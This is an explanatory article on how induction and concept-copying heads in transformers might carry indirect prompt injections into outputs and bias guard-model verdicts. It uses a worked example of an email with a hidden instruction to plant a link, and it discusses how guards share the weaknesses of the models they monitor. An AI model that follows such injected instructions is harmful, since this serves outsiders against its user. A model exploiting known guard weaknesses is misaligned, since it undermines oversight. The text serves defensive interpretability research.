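# Copying and Induction Mechanisms as a Route for Injected Text into Model Outputs and Guard Verdicts

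## Language models, injected text and guard models

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. It writes by choosing one of these pieces, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. Companies build assistants on these models and let them process outside material such as emails, web pages and shared documents. Whoever writes that material can put instructions in it that the assistant may follow, which is called prompt injection. As one defence, developers add a guard model, often another language model, to judge whether the assistant's input or output is acceptable.

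Interpretability research has found components in language models that raise the probability of words already in the input. During a prompt injection, these components might carry an outsider's words into the assistant's reply, and might also pull a guard model's verdict toward the text it is judging. If so, weakening them could make guard models harder to mislead.

Suppose an assistant summarises a user's email, and a message about an unpaid invoice contains, between two ordinary paragraphs, a sentence telling the assistant to put a certain link in the summary. A guard model checks the email before the assistant receives it, and checks the summary before the user sees it. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a similar system for Gemini, the company's assistant. When a user asks Gemini about emails or files, classifiers screen them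 for malicious instructions. Depending on what the classifiers find, the system blocks the response, filters out the unsafe part or lets everything through. If an unsafe link still reaches the summary of an email thread, a later step replaces it with a notice that a suspicious link was removed.

### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. A common word such as "invoice" may be a single token, while a rare surname may take several. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

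Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes the text in a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then computes two updates to the vector at every position. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block transforms what is already at that position. Both add their result to the vector and overwrite nothing, so the vector after the last layer is a plain sum:

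$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{token}} + \sum(\text{attention outputs}) + \sum(\text{feed-forward outputs})$$

This running vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel that all layers use to communicate and that does no processing itself. Information that one layer writes stays there for later layers to read unless one of them deletes it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but an attention head often works with only 64 or 128, so heads can write to separate parts of the stream without disturbing one another.

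To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a matrix, which yields one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "invoice" has a logit of 5 and "contract" a logit of 3, then "invoice" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely, and adding 10 to both logits leaves that ratio unchanged.

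Since the final vector is a sum and the step from vector to logits is linear apart from a rescaling, researchers can calculate how much each component added to each token's logit. Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit attribution. It gives an exact meaning to the statement that a component "promotes" a token, but it does not count the component's indirect influence on the logit through its effects on later components.

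### What an attention head does

An attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head performs two operations. One determines which earlier positions the head draws on. The head compares the vector at the current position $i$ with the vector at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the resulting match scores into weights that add up to one:

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

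The other operation determines what the head writes. It takes the vector at each position, passes it through a second matrix, and adds the results to the residual stream in proportion to the weights:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$$

Training fixes both matrices, $W_{QK}$ (for query and key) and $W_{OV}$ (for output and value), and $d_h$ is the number of dimensions the head works with. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two operations are separable, meaning that where the head takes information from is independent of what it takes and how it writes it.

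Suppose the assistant has written "The sender asks for payment of the" and is about to produce the next token. A head might put most of its weight on the word "invoice" in the email. If its $W_{OV}$ turns the vector for "invoice" into one that raises the logit of "invoice", the head is copying. Another head with the same attention weights could write a vector that lowers the logit of "invoice", or one that only conveys that the word is a singular noun. Attention weights alone therefore do not show how a head affects the output. The best-known copying heads are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it.

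Heads rarely act alone. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a set of components in the model's computational graph, along with the connections that carry information between them, that together contribute to some behaviour.

### Testing whether a component causes a behaviour

Researchers test what causes a model's behavior by interfering with the model while it runs. In an ablation, they switch off a component and observe what the model does. The simplest method replaces the component's output with zeros. Other methods replace it with the component's average output over many inputs, or with its output on another, randomly chosen input.

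Activation patching uses two runs. Researchers record an internal state in one run, insert it at the same place in the other, and let the rest of the computation proceed. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with a pair of prompts for which the model should name different countries: moving the output of one feed-forward block from one run into the other turns the answer from Italy to France. In the email example, one run would contain the outsider's sentence and the other would not. If a head's output from the clean run, inserted into the run with the injection, makes the link less likely to appear in the summary, the head contributed to putting it there. Barez and colleagues write the effect of a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ as

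$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]}))$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h$ is the inserted state and $M$ is some measure of the output, often the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens.

An experiment of this kind can test whether a circuit is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. The circuit is necessary if removing it makes the behaviour worse or rarer. It is sufficient if it produces the behaviour when researchers replace everything outside it with states from a run that lacks the relevant information. According to Barez and colleagues, a small circuit seldom meets both conditions, and the circuits researchers find typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

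Ablation results can mislead in known ways. Replacing a component's output with zeros may put the model into a state that no real input would produce, and the damage is then weak evidence of the component's normal role. Later components can also compensate for a missing one, which researchers call self-repair, so a head may matter even if removing it hardly changes the output. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each ablation with the removal of an equal number of random components, and measuring the effect on other behaviours. The second check is important for anyone who wants to switch off part of a guard and keep using it.

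### Prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to developers' habit of joining their own instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt, then treating the response as if a firm boundary had separated the two.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), distinguishes two forms of prompt injection in its classification of attacks on AI systems. In direct prompt injection, the system's main user is the attacker and adds instructions to the developer's more trusted ones. In a related attack, called a jailbreak, a user tries to get past restrictions on what the model may produce. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who doesn't use the application directly and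 only needs to control something it will read, such as a web page or a document. The user is often the victim of this second form.

Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect injection and argued that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions". More recently, *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defined an indirect injection as one in which instructions in external content gain influence over the system's behaviour even though their source has no legitimate authority to direct it. The email fits this definition because the user, not the sender of the invoice, may tell the assistant what the summary should contain.

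The formulas above help explain why a model can fail to keep instructions and data apart. The same matrices process every token, whether it came from the developer, the user or an email. A model can learn to represent where a passage came from, and developers mark the boundaries to help it, but nothing in the attention calculation enforces the distinction. NIST compares this to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C accepts the resemblance but warns against relying on it. A database engine treats commands and data differently, so programmers can keep them apart with certainty. A language model only predicts the next token, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never have as complete a remedy. Google likewise says that indirect injection is not a problem that can be solved once and for all.

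### Kinds of guard model

A guard may read the user's request, the outside material, the assistant's reply, or several of these together. Its verdict is a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", or a score that the system compares with a threshold. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the guard runs before the assistant. If the score exceeds the threshold, the user receives a fixed message and the assistant never runs. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless requests.

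Guards reach their verdicts in different ways, which affects where copying could enter the process. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares three designs.

The lightest guard model is a classifier with a scoring layer. An encoder, which is a transformer in which every token can attend to the tokens both before and after it, condenses the whole input into a single vector $h$. The scoring layer multiplies $h$ by a small matrix to get one score per label, and the guard picks the label with the highest score. Na's guard has three such layers, which classify whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The guard generates no text, so a head that promoted a word of the email would have no next word to affect, but it could still influence $h$.

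A generative guard is a language model of the same general type as the assistant, further trained to write its verdict as text. Meta's Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe". The verdict is an ordinary next token, so it depends on the same logits that copying heads raise and lower. Some systems use those logits directly and ignore the written verdict. Zhang and colleagues ask a model to grade a request with a digit from 0 to 9, apply the softmax to the ten digits' logits alone, and average the digits, weighted by the resulting probabilities. They do this once for how malicious the request is and once for how benign it is, then combine the two scores.

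A reasoning guard writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Each token of reasoning requires another pass through the model, so by Na's calculation a chain of about a hundred tokens makes the guard use roughly a hundred times as much computation as a classifier, or more if the model is larger. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a guard that can reason before its verdict and that applies policies supplied when it runs instead of a fixed list of forbidden categories. Injected text can affect this kind of guard twice, first in its reasoning and then in its verdict, because the reasoning becomes part of the context for the verdict.

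Unlike these models, a probe is a small classifier that takes another model's internal states as input instead of text, here those of the assistant while it processes the email. In the simplest case, it measures how far the state points in one particular direction. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that probes are appealing because they reuse computation the assistant has already done, which takes far less computation than having a second language model process the text. Developers have used probes to detect unsafe requests and, as *Latent Undertow* (2026) notes, attempts at prompt injection. A simple probe has no attention heads of its own, but the assistant's heads have already helped produce the states it receives.

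NIST cautions that guards based on language models can themselves be attacked, and that they may fail at the same time as the model they monitor. A shared architecture is one plausible reason. If injected text in an email exploits something both models do, the guard is likely to fail along with the model it monitors.

### Three ways for text to pass through

It is easy to say that injected text "gets through" a system, and the phrase covers three different events.

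The model may reproduce the text, so that words from the email appear in the summary. This is not necessarily a failure, because a good summary might mention that the email contains a request to include a link, and any summary of an invoice has to repeat the amount. Researchers can measure reproduction by comparing the summary with the email.

The injected text may steer the output, meaning the assistant does what the outsider asked. The assistant can do this without repeating any of the text. If the hidden sentence is an instruction to leave out the due date, the assistant can follow it by writing a summary that omits the date and copies nothing from the sentence. The evidence for steering is a difference between the assistant's output with the sentence and its output without it.

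Injected text may also change the guard's verdict. This effect is harder to identify because a guard's verdict should depend on the text. A guard that labels an email unsafe because it found a hidden instruction has worked properly. The problem arises when the verdict shifts because of the words an email contains, regardless of what they mean there. For example, an email about product safety may use the word "safe" a dozen times, and a generative guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe" might be more likely to answer "safe" for that reason alone. Detecting this requires varying the wording of the text while keeping its meaning constant.

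A copying head changes the probability of particular tokens, so it is most directly relevant to whether a model reproduces injected text. Linking the same head to a model's obedience to injected instructions, or to a guard model's errors, requires further evidence.

### The hypothesis in four premises

The idea that copying circuits are a route for injected text, and a useful place to intervene in a guard, depends on four premises:

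1. Language models have circuits that raise the probability of text already in their context.
2. These circuits carry injected text into outputs.
3. A guard built on a language model has such circuits too, and they pull its verdict toward the text it reads.
4. Developers can weaken the circuits without costing the guard what it needs.

Premise 1 concerns an ordinary ability that a useful assistant needs, such as repeating a sender's name, and copying circuits are one way for a model to do this. Premise 2 adds a causal claim about injected text. Whether that claim holds may depend on whether the model is reproducing the text or being steered by it, since a model could copy an instruction with one set of attention heads and follow it with another.

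Premise 3 is that a guard keeps the copying circuits of the language model it was built from and that its verdict depends on them. The first part could be true without the second, because further training may have made the verdict depend on other components. Finding an induction head inside a guard would establish only the first part. Establishing the second requires an intervention on the copying circuits that changes the verdict.

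Success on Premise 4 could also make the guard worse at its job. A guard has to consult the email, the policy it applies and sometimes worked examples, all of which are in its context. Zhang and colleagues' method, for example, relies on graded examples in the prompt to define what each digit means. If the heads that repeat an outsider's words also let a guard use its policy and examples, weakening them would remove some of the guard's judgement along with the fault.

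## Induction heads and the copying of repeated sequences

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues analyzed small transformers that had attention layers but no feed-forward blocks, and in the two-layer models they found and named induction heads. These heads work for any pair of tokens, so a model can use them to repeat a name that never occurred in its training data. Researchers understand induction heads better than any other circuit that raises the probability of text already in the context, and this circuit gives Premise 1 its firmest support. Induction heads act only when the context contains a particular kind of repetition, which limits the injected text they could copy.

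### Two heads in two layers

An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. At each position, the previous-token head attends to the position before it and adds a record of that position's token to the residual stream. For example, a model might split the made-up surname "Zorvath" into the tokens "Zor" and "vath". After the previous-token head runs, the vector at "vath" encodes both "vath" and the token before it, "Zor".

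When "Zor" appears again, the induction head compares it with the records at all earlier positions. The record stored at "vath" matches, so the head attends to "vath" rather than to the earlier "Zor", and copies "vath".

In symbols, let $e(t)$ be the vector with which the model first represents token $t$, and leave aside position information and rescaling. After the previous-token head has run, the vector at position $j$ is

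$$x_j = e(t_j) + e(t_{j-1})\,W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$$

The induction head's match score between the current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ then includes the term

$$e(t_i)\; W_{QK}\,(W_{OV}^{\text{prev}})^{\top}\; e(t_{j-1})^{\top}$$

The product of matrices in the middle joins the two heads. If it yields high values when the tokens on either side of it are the same, the score is high wherever the token before position $j$ equals the current token. The token at $j$ itself has no influence on this term. It matters only for the output, where the head adds

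$$a_{ij}\; e(t_j)\, W_{OV}\, W_U$$

to the logits. Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. Elhage and colleagues call the arrangement K-composition, because the earlier head alters the keys, the vectors that the later head searches through.

A single ordinary layer cannot do this. Its match scores depend only on the two tokens being compared and their positions, and the vector for "vath" contains nothing about "Zor" until some head adds it. One-layer models do copy, but their heads attend to tokens that could plausibly come next according to statistics learned in training, and an invented surname has no such statistics.

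*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) compared one-layer and two-layer models on text generated from the letter statistics of Shakespeare. In each sequence, a few trigger characters were each always followed by a particular character. That character changed from one sequence to the next, so a model could learn the pairs only from the sequence itself. After a pair's first occurrence, a two-layer model predicted its second character with over 99 per cent accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95 per cent when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55 per cent.

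Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested the explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where training sets $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ squeezes it to a value between 0 and 1. This gives a head the record it needs without a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change learned to make much better use of earlier text, which ordinary one-layer models never did, and two-layer models learned it sooner.

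Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described another test of this account in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Redwood replaced the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the performance lost by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending only to the start of the text and to exact matches recovered about 65 per cent. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10 per cent. The two-step description therefore captures most, but not all, of what an induction head does, even in a tiny model.

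There is more than one way to build the circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has induction heads that use token positions. In this version, which also takes two layers, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

### A worked example

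Suppose an email reads "Invoice from Zorvath. Pay Zor", and the model has to predict the next token. The numbers below are invented for illustration. The match scores already include the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$.

| Position | Token | Record of the token before | Match score with the last "Zor" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start of text) | none | 4 | 0.018 |
| 2 | Invoice | (start of text) | 0 | 0.0003 |
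| 3 | from | Invoice | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | Zor | from | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | vath | Zor | 8 | 0.980 |
| 6 | . | vath | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 7 | Pay | . | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 8 | Zor | Pay | 0 | 0.0003 |

In the softmax, the score of 8 at "vath" becomes $e^8 \approx 2981$, the score of 4 becomes about 55, and each of the six zeros becomes 1, so "vath" receives $2981/3042$, or 98 per cent, of the attention.

Let the head add 7 to the logit of a token that receives all its attention. It then adds $0.98 \times 7 = 6.86$ to the logit of "vath". If the rest of the model gave "vath" a probability of $p = 0.001$, and the head's effect on other tokens is negligible, the new probability is

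$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{6.86}}{1 - p + p\,e^{6.86}} \approx 0.49$$

One head has taken an almost impossible token to nearly even odds.

If the email ended with a name that had not appeared before, no record would match, and the start of the text would receive about 89 per cent of the attention in this example. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads do attend to the first token when there is no match, and that they write almost nothing from there. These heads therefore have little effect over much of an ordinary text.

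### Recognising a copying matrix

To see whether a head copies, one can multiply out its output side for every token in the vocabulary. With $E$ as the matrix whose rows are the vectors $e(t)$, the product

$$C = E\,W_{OV}\,W_U$$

is a table with one row and one column per token. The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ is the amount that full attention to token $s$ adds to the logit of token $t$. For a copying head, the entries on the diagonal, where $s = t$, should be large and positive. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues wanted a summary.

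They used eigenvalues to test for copying. If $vC = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ is positive, then $v$ is a mixture of tokens that raises its own logits, so attention to these tokens makes the same tokens more likely. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, so a large surplus of positive ones is unlikely to be chance. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying. The same test, applied to the joining matrix in the match score, shows whether a head matches identical tokens. In their two-layer model, every induction head scored near the maximum on both tests.

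The eigenvalue test can mislead, as Elhage and colleagues warned. A matrix can copy on average and still make some tokens lower their own logits. For example, the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (−3, −1) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but the −1 on its diagonal means that the second token lowers its own logit. For a guard with a small set of verdict words, looking up the entries for those words directly would be safer.

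### Scores on repeated random tokens

Feed-forward blocks make it much harder to read a circuit from a model's matrices, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Random tokens are a strict test because knowledge of language doesn't help predict them.

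For the prefix-matching score, they generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times and measured how much of its attention the head put on the positions that induction would predict. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, used a version with a single repetition of $n$ tokens, usually 50:

$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\;i-(n-1)}$$

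Position $i - n$ holds the earlier occurrence of the current token, and position $i-(n-1)$ holds the token after it. A score of 1 means the head always puts all its attention on position $i-(n-1)$.

The copying score measures how much the head raises the logit of the attended token relative to the other tokens in the sample, on a scale from −1 to 1. In models of more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads attend to the token that would continue the repetition but lower its logit relative to the others. A high prefix-matching score alone therefore does not show whether a head promotes or suppresses the repeated token.

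A head that passes the test can have other functions. In a 40-layer model, one head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 and a copying score of only 0.20 also attended to the matching words of a sentence in another language and helped the model translate it.

### A sudden change in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared abruptly in every ordinary model with more than one layer, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text. For the large models, this was 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training.

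The models' in-context learning, which is their ability to use what is in the context without any change to their weights, improved in the same window. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. A nat is a unit of prediction error on a logarithmic scale, and a difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

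In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, the models were better after the change at completing "Dursleys", a name that recurs throughout the passage. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". The rule that helps a model complete repeated names also makes it predict the earlier continuation when the text has a new one.

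In later work, Bietti and colleagues found that models first learn which tokens generally follow which, and only then the pairs specific to a sequence. Within the induction circuit, the models learned the output side first and then learned to attend to the right positions.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, simplified the problem further with a two-layer model that reads pairs of items and labels, then has to give the label for one of the items. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, training can only move the weights along 19 directions, however large the model. In experiments, the weights grew substantially along only three of these, one for each step of the circuit: each label attends to the item before it, the final item attends to the label that followed the same item earlier, and the model outputs that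 label. A model that could change only along these three directions learned the task in almost the same way, and slightly faster. The time until the circuit appeared grew with the square of the context length.

In models trained on natural text, Aoyama and colleagues could predict the moment from two training settings, the batch size $B$ (the number of text passages per update of the weights) and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens per passage):

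$$\text{updates until emergence} \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

The number of parameters made no significant difference. Predicted and observed times correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. By this formula, doubling the context size cuts the number of updates by about 35 per cent, though the model processes about 30 per cent more tokens in total.

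Muşat and colleagues, using a different task, found that induction heads took longer to emerge with longer contexts. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar disagreement with another study of artificial recall tasks. They suggest that a longer context makes the right position harder to find but, in natural text, also contains more repeated word pairs to learn from.

Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. If either value was too low, no induction heads formed. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Names, quotations and fixed phrases recur with the same continuation in almost any large collection of text, so any transformer trained on such a collection should develop induction heads, including one that a developer later turns into a guard.

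### What the causal evidence covers

Induction heads and in-context learning appear together, but this does not prove that one produces the other. Olsson and colleagues suggested, as an alternative, that a model may first learn to combine heads across layers at this point, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible.

Ablations can separate these possibilities, and Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 of them on their small models. In models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. This evidence is solid for these models because only attention can bring in information from earlier tokens, and the heads' contributions to the logits add up. Removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with feed-forward blocks, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret there, because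 a feed-forward block may still work well without a head it normally uses, or malfunction without one that contributed nothing useful.

Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their larger models, because the compute required grows faster than model size. They also had only about 15 training snapshots of each large model, compared with 200 of each small one. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and as medium and correlational for large models.

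*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) narrows the gap with ablations on models of up to 3 billion parameters. The researchers ranked heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the output of the top ones with its average. This harmed next-token prediction more at later positions in the text, as expected if the model had lost its ability to reuse earlier passages. On tasks explained by a few examples in the prompt, removing function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task, did more harm than removing induction heads. This makes it unlikely that induction heads are the main mechanism for every kind of in-context learning, which was the broadest form of the 2022 hypothesis.

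The feed-forward blocks also matter for plain copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examines eight small open models whose best induction heads had prefix-matching scores between 0.87 and 0.98, against about 0.01 for a random head. Switching off the best head made a model worse at completing copied sequences. Switching off the feed-forward block in the same layer did as much damage or more. In the smallest model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the block and by 1.41 without the head. Removing a whole block is a cruder intervention, so the comparison does not show that the block does the copying, but it does suggest that an induction head works as part of a larger system. In their survey, Barez and colleagues likewise describe the mechanism as more complex in larger models but based on the same principle.

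### More induction heads, better learning?

If induction heads drive in-context learning, a model with more or stronger induction heads should learn better from its context. Across the eight models in *Reading Without a Reader*, those with higher induction scores tended to gain more from context, but with so few models, a correlation of that size would arise by chance about one time in seven.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, some on natural text alone and others on natural text mixed with short copying exercises. Each exercise was a sequence of 20 random tokens, repeated once. At the start of training, an exercise preceded half of the natural passages on average, and this share fell steadily to zero. All models of a given size received the same amount of computation, so the exercises replaced some of the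 natural text.

In the two smaller model sizes, the exercises produced induction heads in earlier layers, and the best variant had slightly more induction heads. However, standard benchmark scores were almost the same with and without the exercises at every size (24.3 against 24.2 for the best variant at 1 billion parameters), and the models trained only on natural text were consistently better at predicting ordinary text.

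The results for the 1-billion-parameter models are less clear than the paper's title suggests. The model trained on natural text had the stronger induction heads, with 12 scoring above zero against 6 in the other model. It also did better on a set of simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, which is compatible with the idea that more induction helps.

Ablations give a better measure of how much a model relies on these heads. Sabry and Belz compared switching off the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer with switching off as many random heads. In the largest models, removing induction heads lowered performance on the simple tasks by 19.5 per cent after training on natural text and by 14.5 per cent after training with the copying exercises. Removing random heads lowered it by 4.0 and 2.6 per cent respectively. Removing induction heads also did more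 harm than removing random heads in the smaller models, although the numbers are noisy. In the smallest model trained on natural text, removing random heads improved the score by 17 per cent.

Sabry and Belz conclude that researchers can make a mechanism more visible without making it "load-bearing", or necessary for the task. They suggest that the early exercises created spare copying heads that can replace one another. Their models were small and processed at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so induction may matter more in systems that process long documents.

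Kapl and colleagues found a case in which greater reliance on induction heads did accompany better learning. They compared an ordinary model with one that grew from 4 layers to 36 during training by repeated duplication of some of its layers. Duplication spread the early induction heads through the network, and ten of the twelve strongest in the finished model descended from two heads in the original four layers. This model gained more from context than the ordinary one, and removing its induction heads did more damage. But duplicating layers changes far more than induction, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from these heads.

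Sabry and Belz suspect that their models have spare copying heads. If a guard has them too, switching off its highest-scoring copying heads may leave much of the copying in place.

### When the circuit fires

The circuit needs a recurring prefix, meaning one or more tokens from earlier in the context that appear again at the position where the model is about to write. Injected text that meets this condition gets the same boost as any other text, so the heads that help an assistant copy an invoice number would also help it copy a link that an outsider planted.

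When the assistant is about to write the first token of the planted link in its summary, an induction head may have nothing to match. Once the assistant has written that token, the head matches it to the earlier occurrence in the email and promotes the second token, and this repeats until the link is complete. Induction heads are therefore much better suited to continuing a copy than to starting one. Something else has to make the assistant begin the link, such as obedience to the hidden instruction. Removing the induction heads might then garble the link rather than prevent it.

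Induction heads help most with copying long, unusual strings. A common token such as "the" matches in dozens of places, and the head spreads its attention over all of them unless it also compares the preceding tokens. A rare fragment of a name or web address may match in only one place. Bietti and colleagues also observed that their models often relied on the retrieved token when general statistics made it unlikely, which is the case with an invented name.

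Injected text can also share a prefix with legitimate text. If a phrase occurs twice in the email with different continuations, the head's attention divides between them. In the worked example, a second continuation of "Zor" with the same match score would lower the probability of "vath" from 49 to about 3 per cent, because each continuation would receive half of the added logit. A head that compares several preceding tokens would attend more to whichever passage more closely resembles the current one.

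Induction copying requires a prefix from the earlier text to recur, and much injected text does not meet that condition. For example, an assistant can obey an instruction to leave out the due date without repeating any prefix from that instruction in its summary. A paraphrase does not match token by token either. However, some induction heads work with looser matches, as the translating head in Olsson and colleagues' large model shows, and other heads copy whole words or concepts.

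For a guard that writes its verdict as a word, the relevant prefix is the text immediately before the verdict. In the email about product safety, an induction head will promote "safe" only if the word appears somewhere after the same tokens that precede the verdict. The developer knows which tokens precede the verdict and can search incoming text for them. If they do not occur there and the guard still leans toward "safe", the cause must be something other than exact-match induction, such as contextual entrainment, in which a token becomes more probable merely because it has appeared in the context.

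## Copying without an exact repetition

Exact-match induction cannot explain how an assistant summarises a French invoice in English, because the assistant has to carry over the meaning of words whose tokens never recur in its reply. Nor can it explain how an assistant finds the clause that answers a question about a long contract, since the clause may share no prefix with the question. Researchers have found other forms of copying that are triggered by the meaning of a word, by a question, or by the mere presence of a word in the context. Injected text can trigger some of these much more easily than it can trigger exact-match induction.

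### Copying whole words

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy a word as a unit. They used names and phrases that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a model may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt contained a string of random tokens, the word, the same string again, and then the word's first token. At the last token of the repeated string, an ordinary induction head promotes "w". A head that carries the whole word should also help the model predict "ax" one step later.

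They tested this with activation patching. In the clean run, "waxwing" had appeared earlier in the prompt. In the other run, different random tokens filled the first half, so the model had no earlier "waxwing" to copy. The researchers took one head's output at the last random token of the clean run, inserted it at the same position in the other run, and measured how much more likely "ax" became after "w":

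$$\text{concept score}(h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \Big[P(c_2 \mid \text{output of } h \text{ inserted}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{nothing inserted})\Big]$$

Here $c_2$ is the second token of the word $c$, and $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of 1,024 names and phrases. The inserted output is one position too early to change the logit of "ax" directly, so any effect must pass through later attention layers. A parallel test used random tokens instead of words and measured the effect on the next token. This test identifies ordinary induction heads, which Feucht and colleagues call token induction heads.

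In all four models tested, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, few heads ranked high for both token induction and concept induction. The two types of head also attend to different tokens. When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token induction heads attend to "window" and concept induction heads attend to "ane". Only the last token of a word can draw on all the word's earlier tokens, which makes it the natural place for a model to assemble the word's meaning. Some heads also raised the probability of later tokens in a random string, but these effects were at most a third as large as for real words.

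Ablation separated the two routes more clearly. The researchers gave each model a list of ten words and had it complete a second list of their English translations, synonyms or antonyms, or of the same words repeated. In Llama-2-7b, switching off the top concept induction heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not the copying of nonsense tokens. Switching off the top token induction heads destroyed nonsense copying and left translation intact. Copying of ordinary English words survived either ablation, because either route can copy them. The results for token induction heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9b, which had much less training than the other models.

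The researchers also asked the ablated models to copy whole passages. With its top 32 token induction heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied verbatim. It kept most of the content but reordered the phrases and dropped one. Under the same ablation, Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as a single expression.

Switching off token induction heads would therefore probably affect a planted web address more than an instruction in plain English. The instruction has a second route into the summary and could appear there in different words. If it did, a filter that searches the summary for exact wording from the email would miss it.

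Concept induction heads can carry a word's meaning from one language into another. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of these heads from a prompt that translated the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. But a single head ranked first for both roles in each of the two Llama models, so the two kinds of head are not entirely separate.

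*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies the same distinction to pronouns. A model has to use the pronoun a text has given one person, even when the text also contains a different pronoun for someone else. Token-level copying would favour the most recent pronoun, while concept-level copying would retrieve the occupation-pronoun pair. Removing a small set of concept-copying heads caused large and consistent drops in accuracy.

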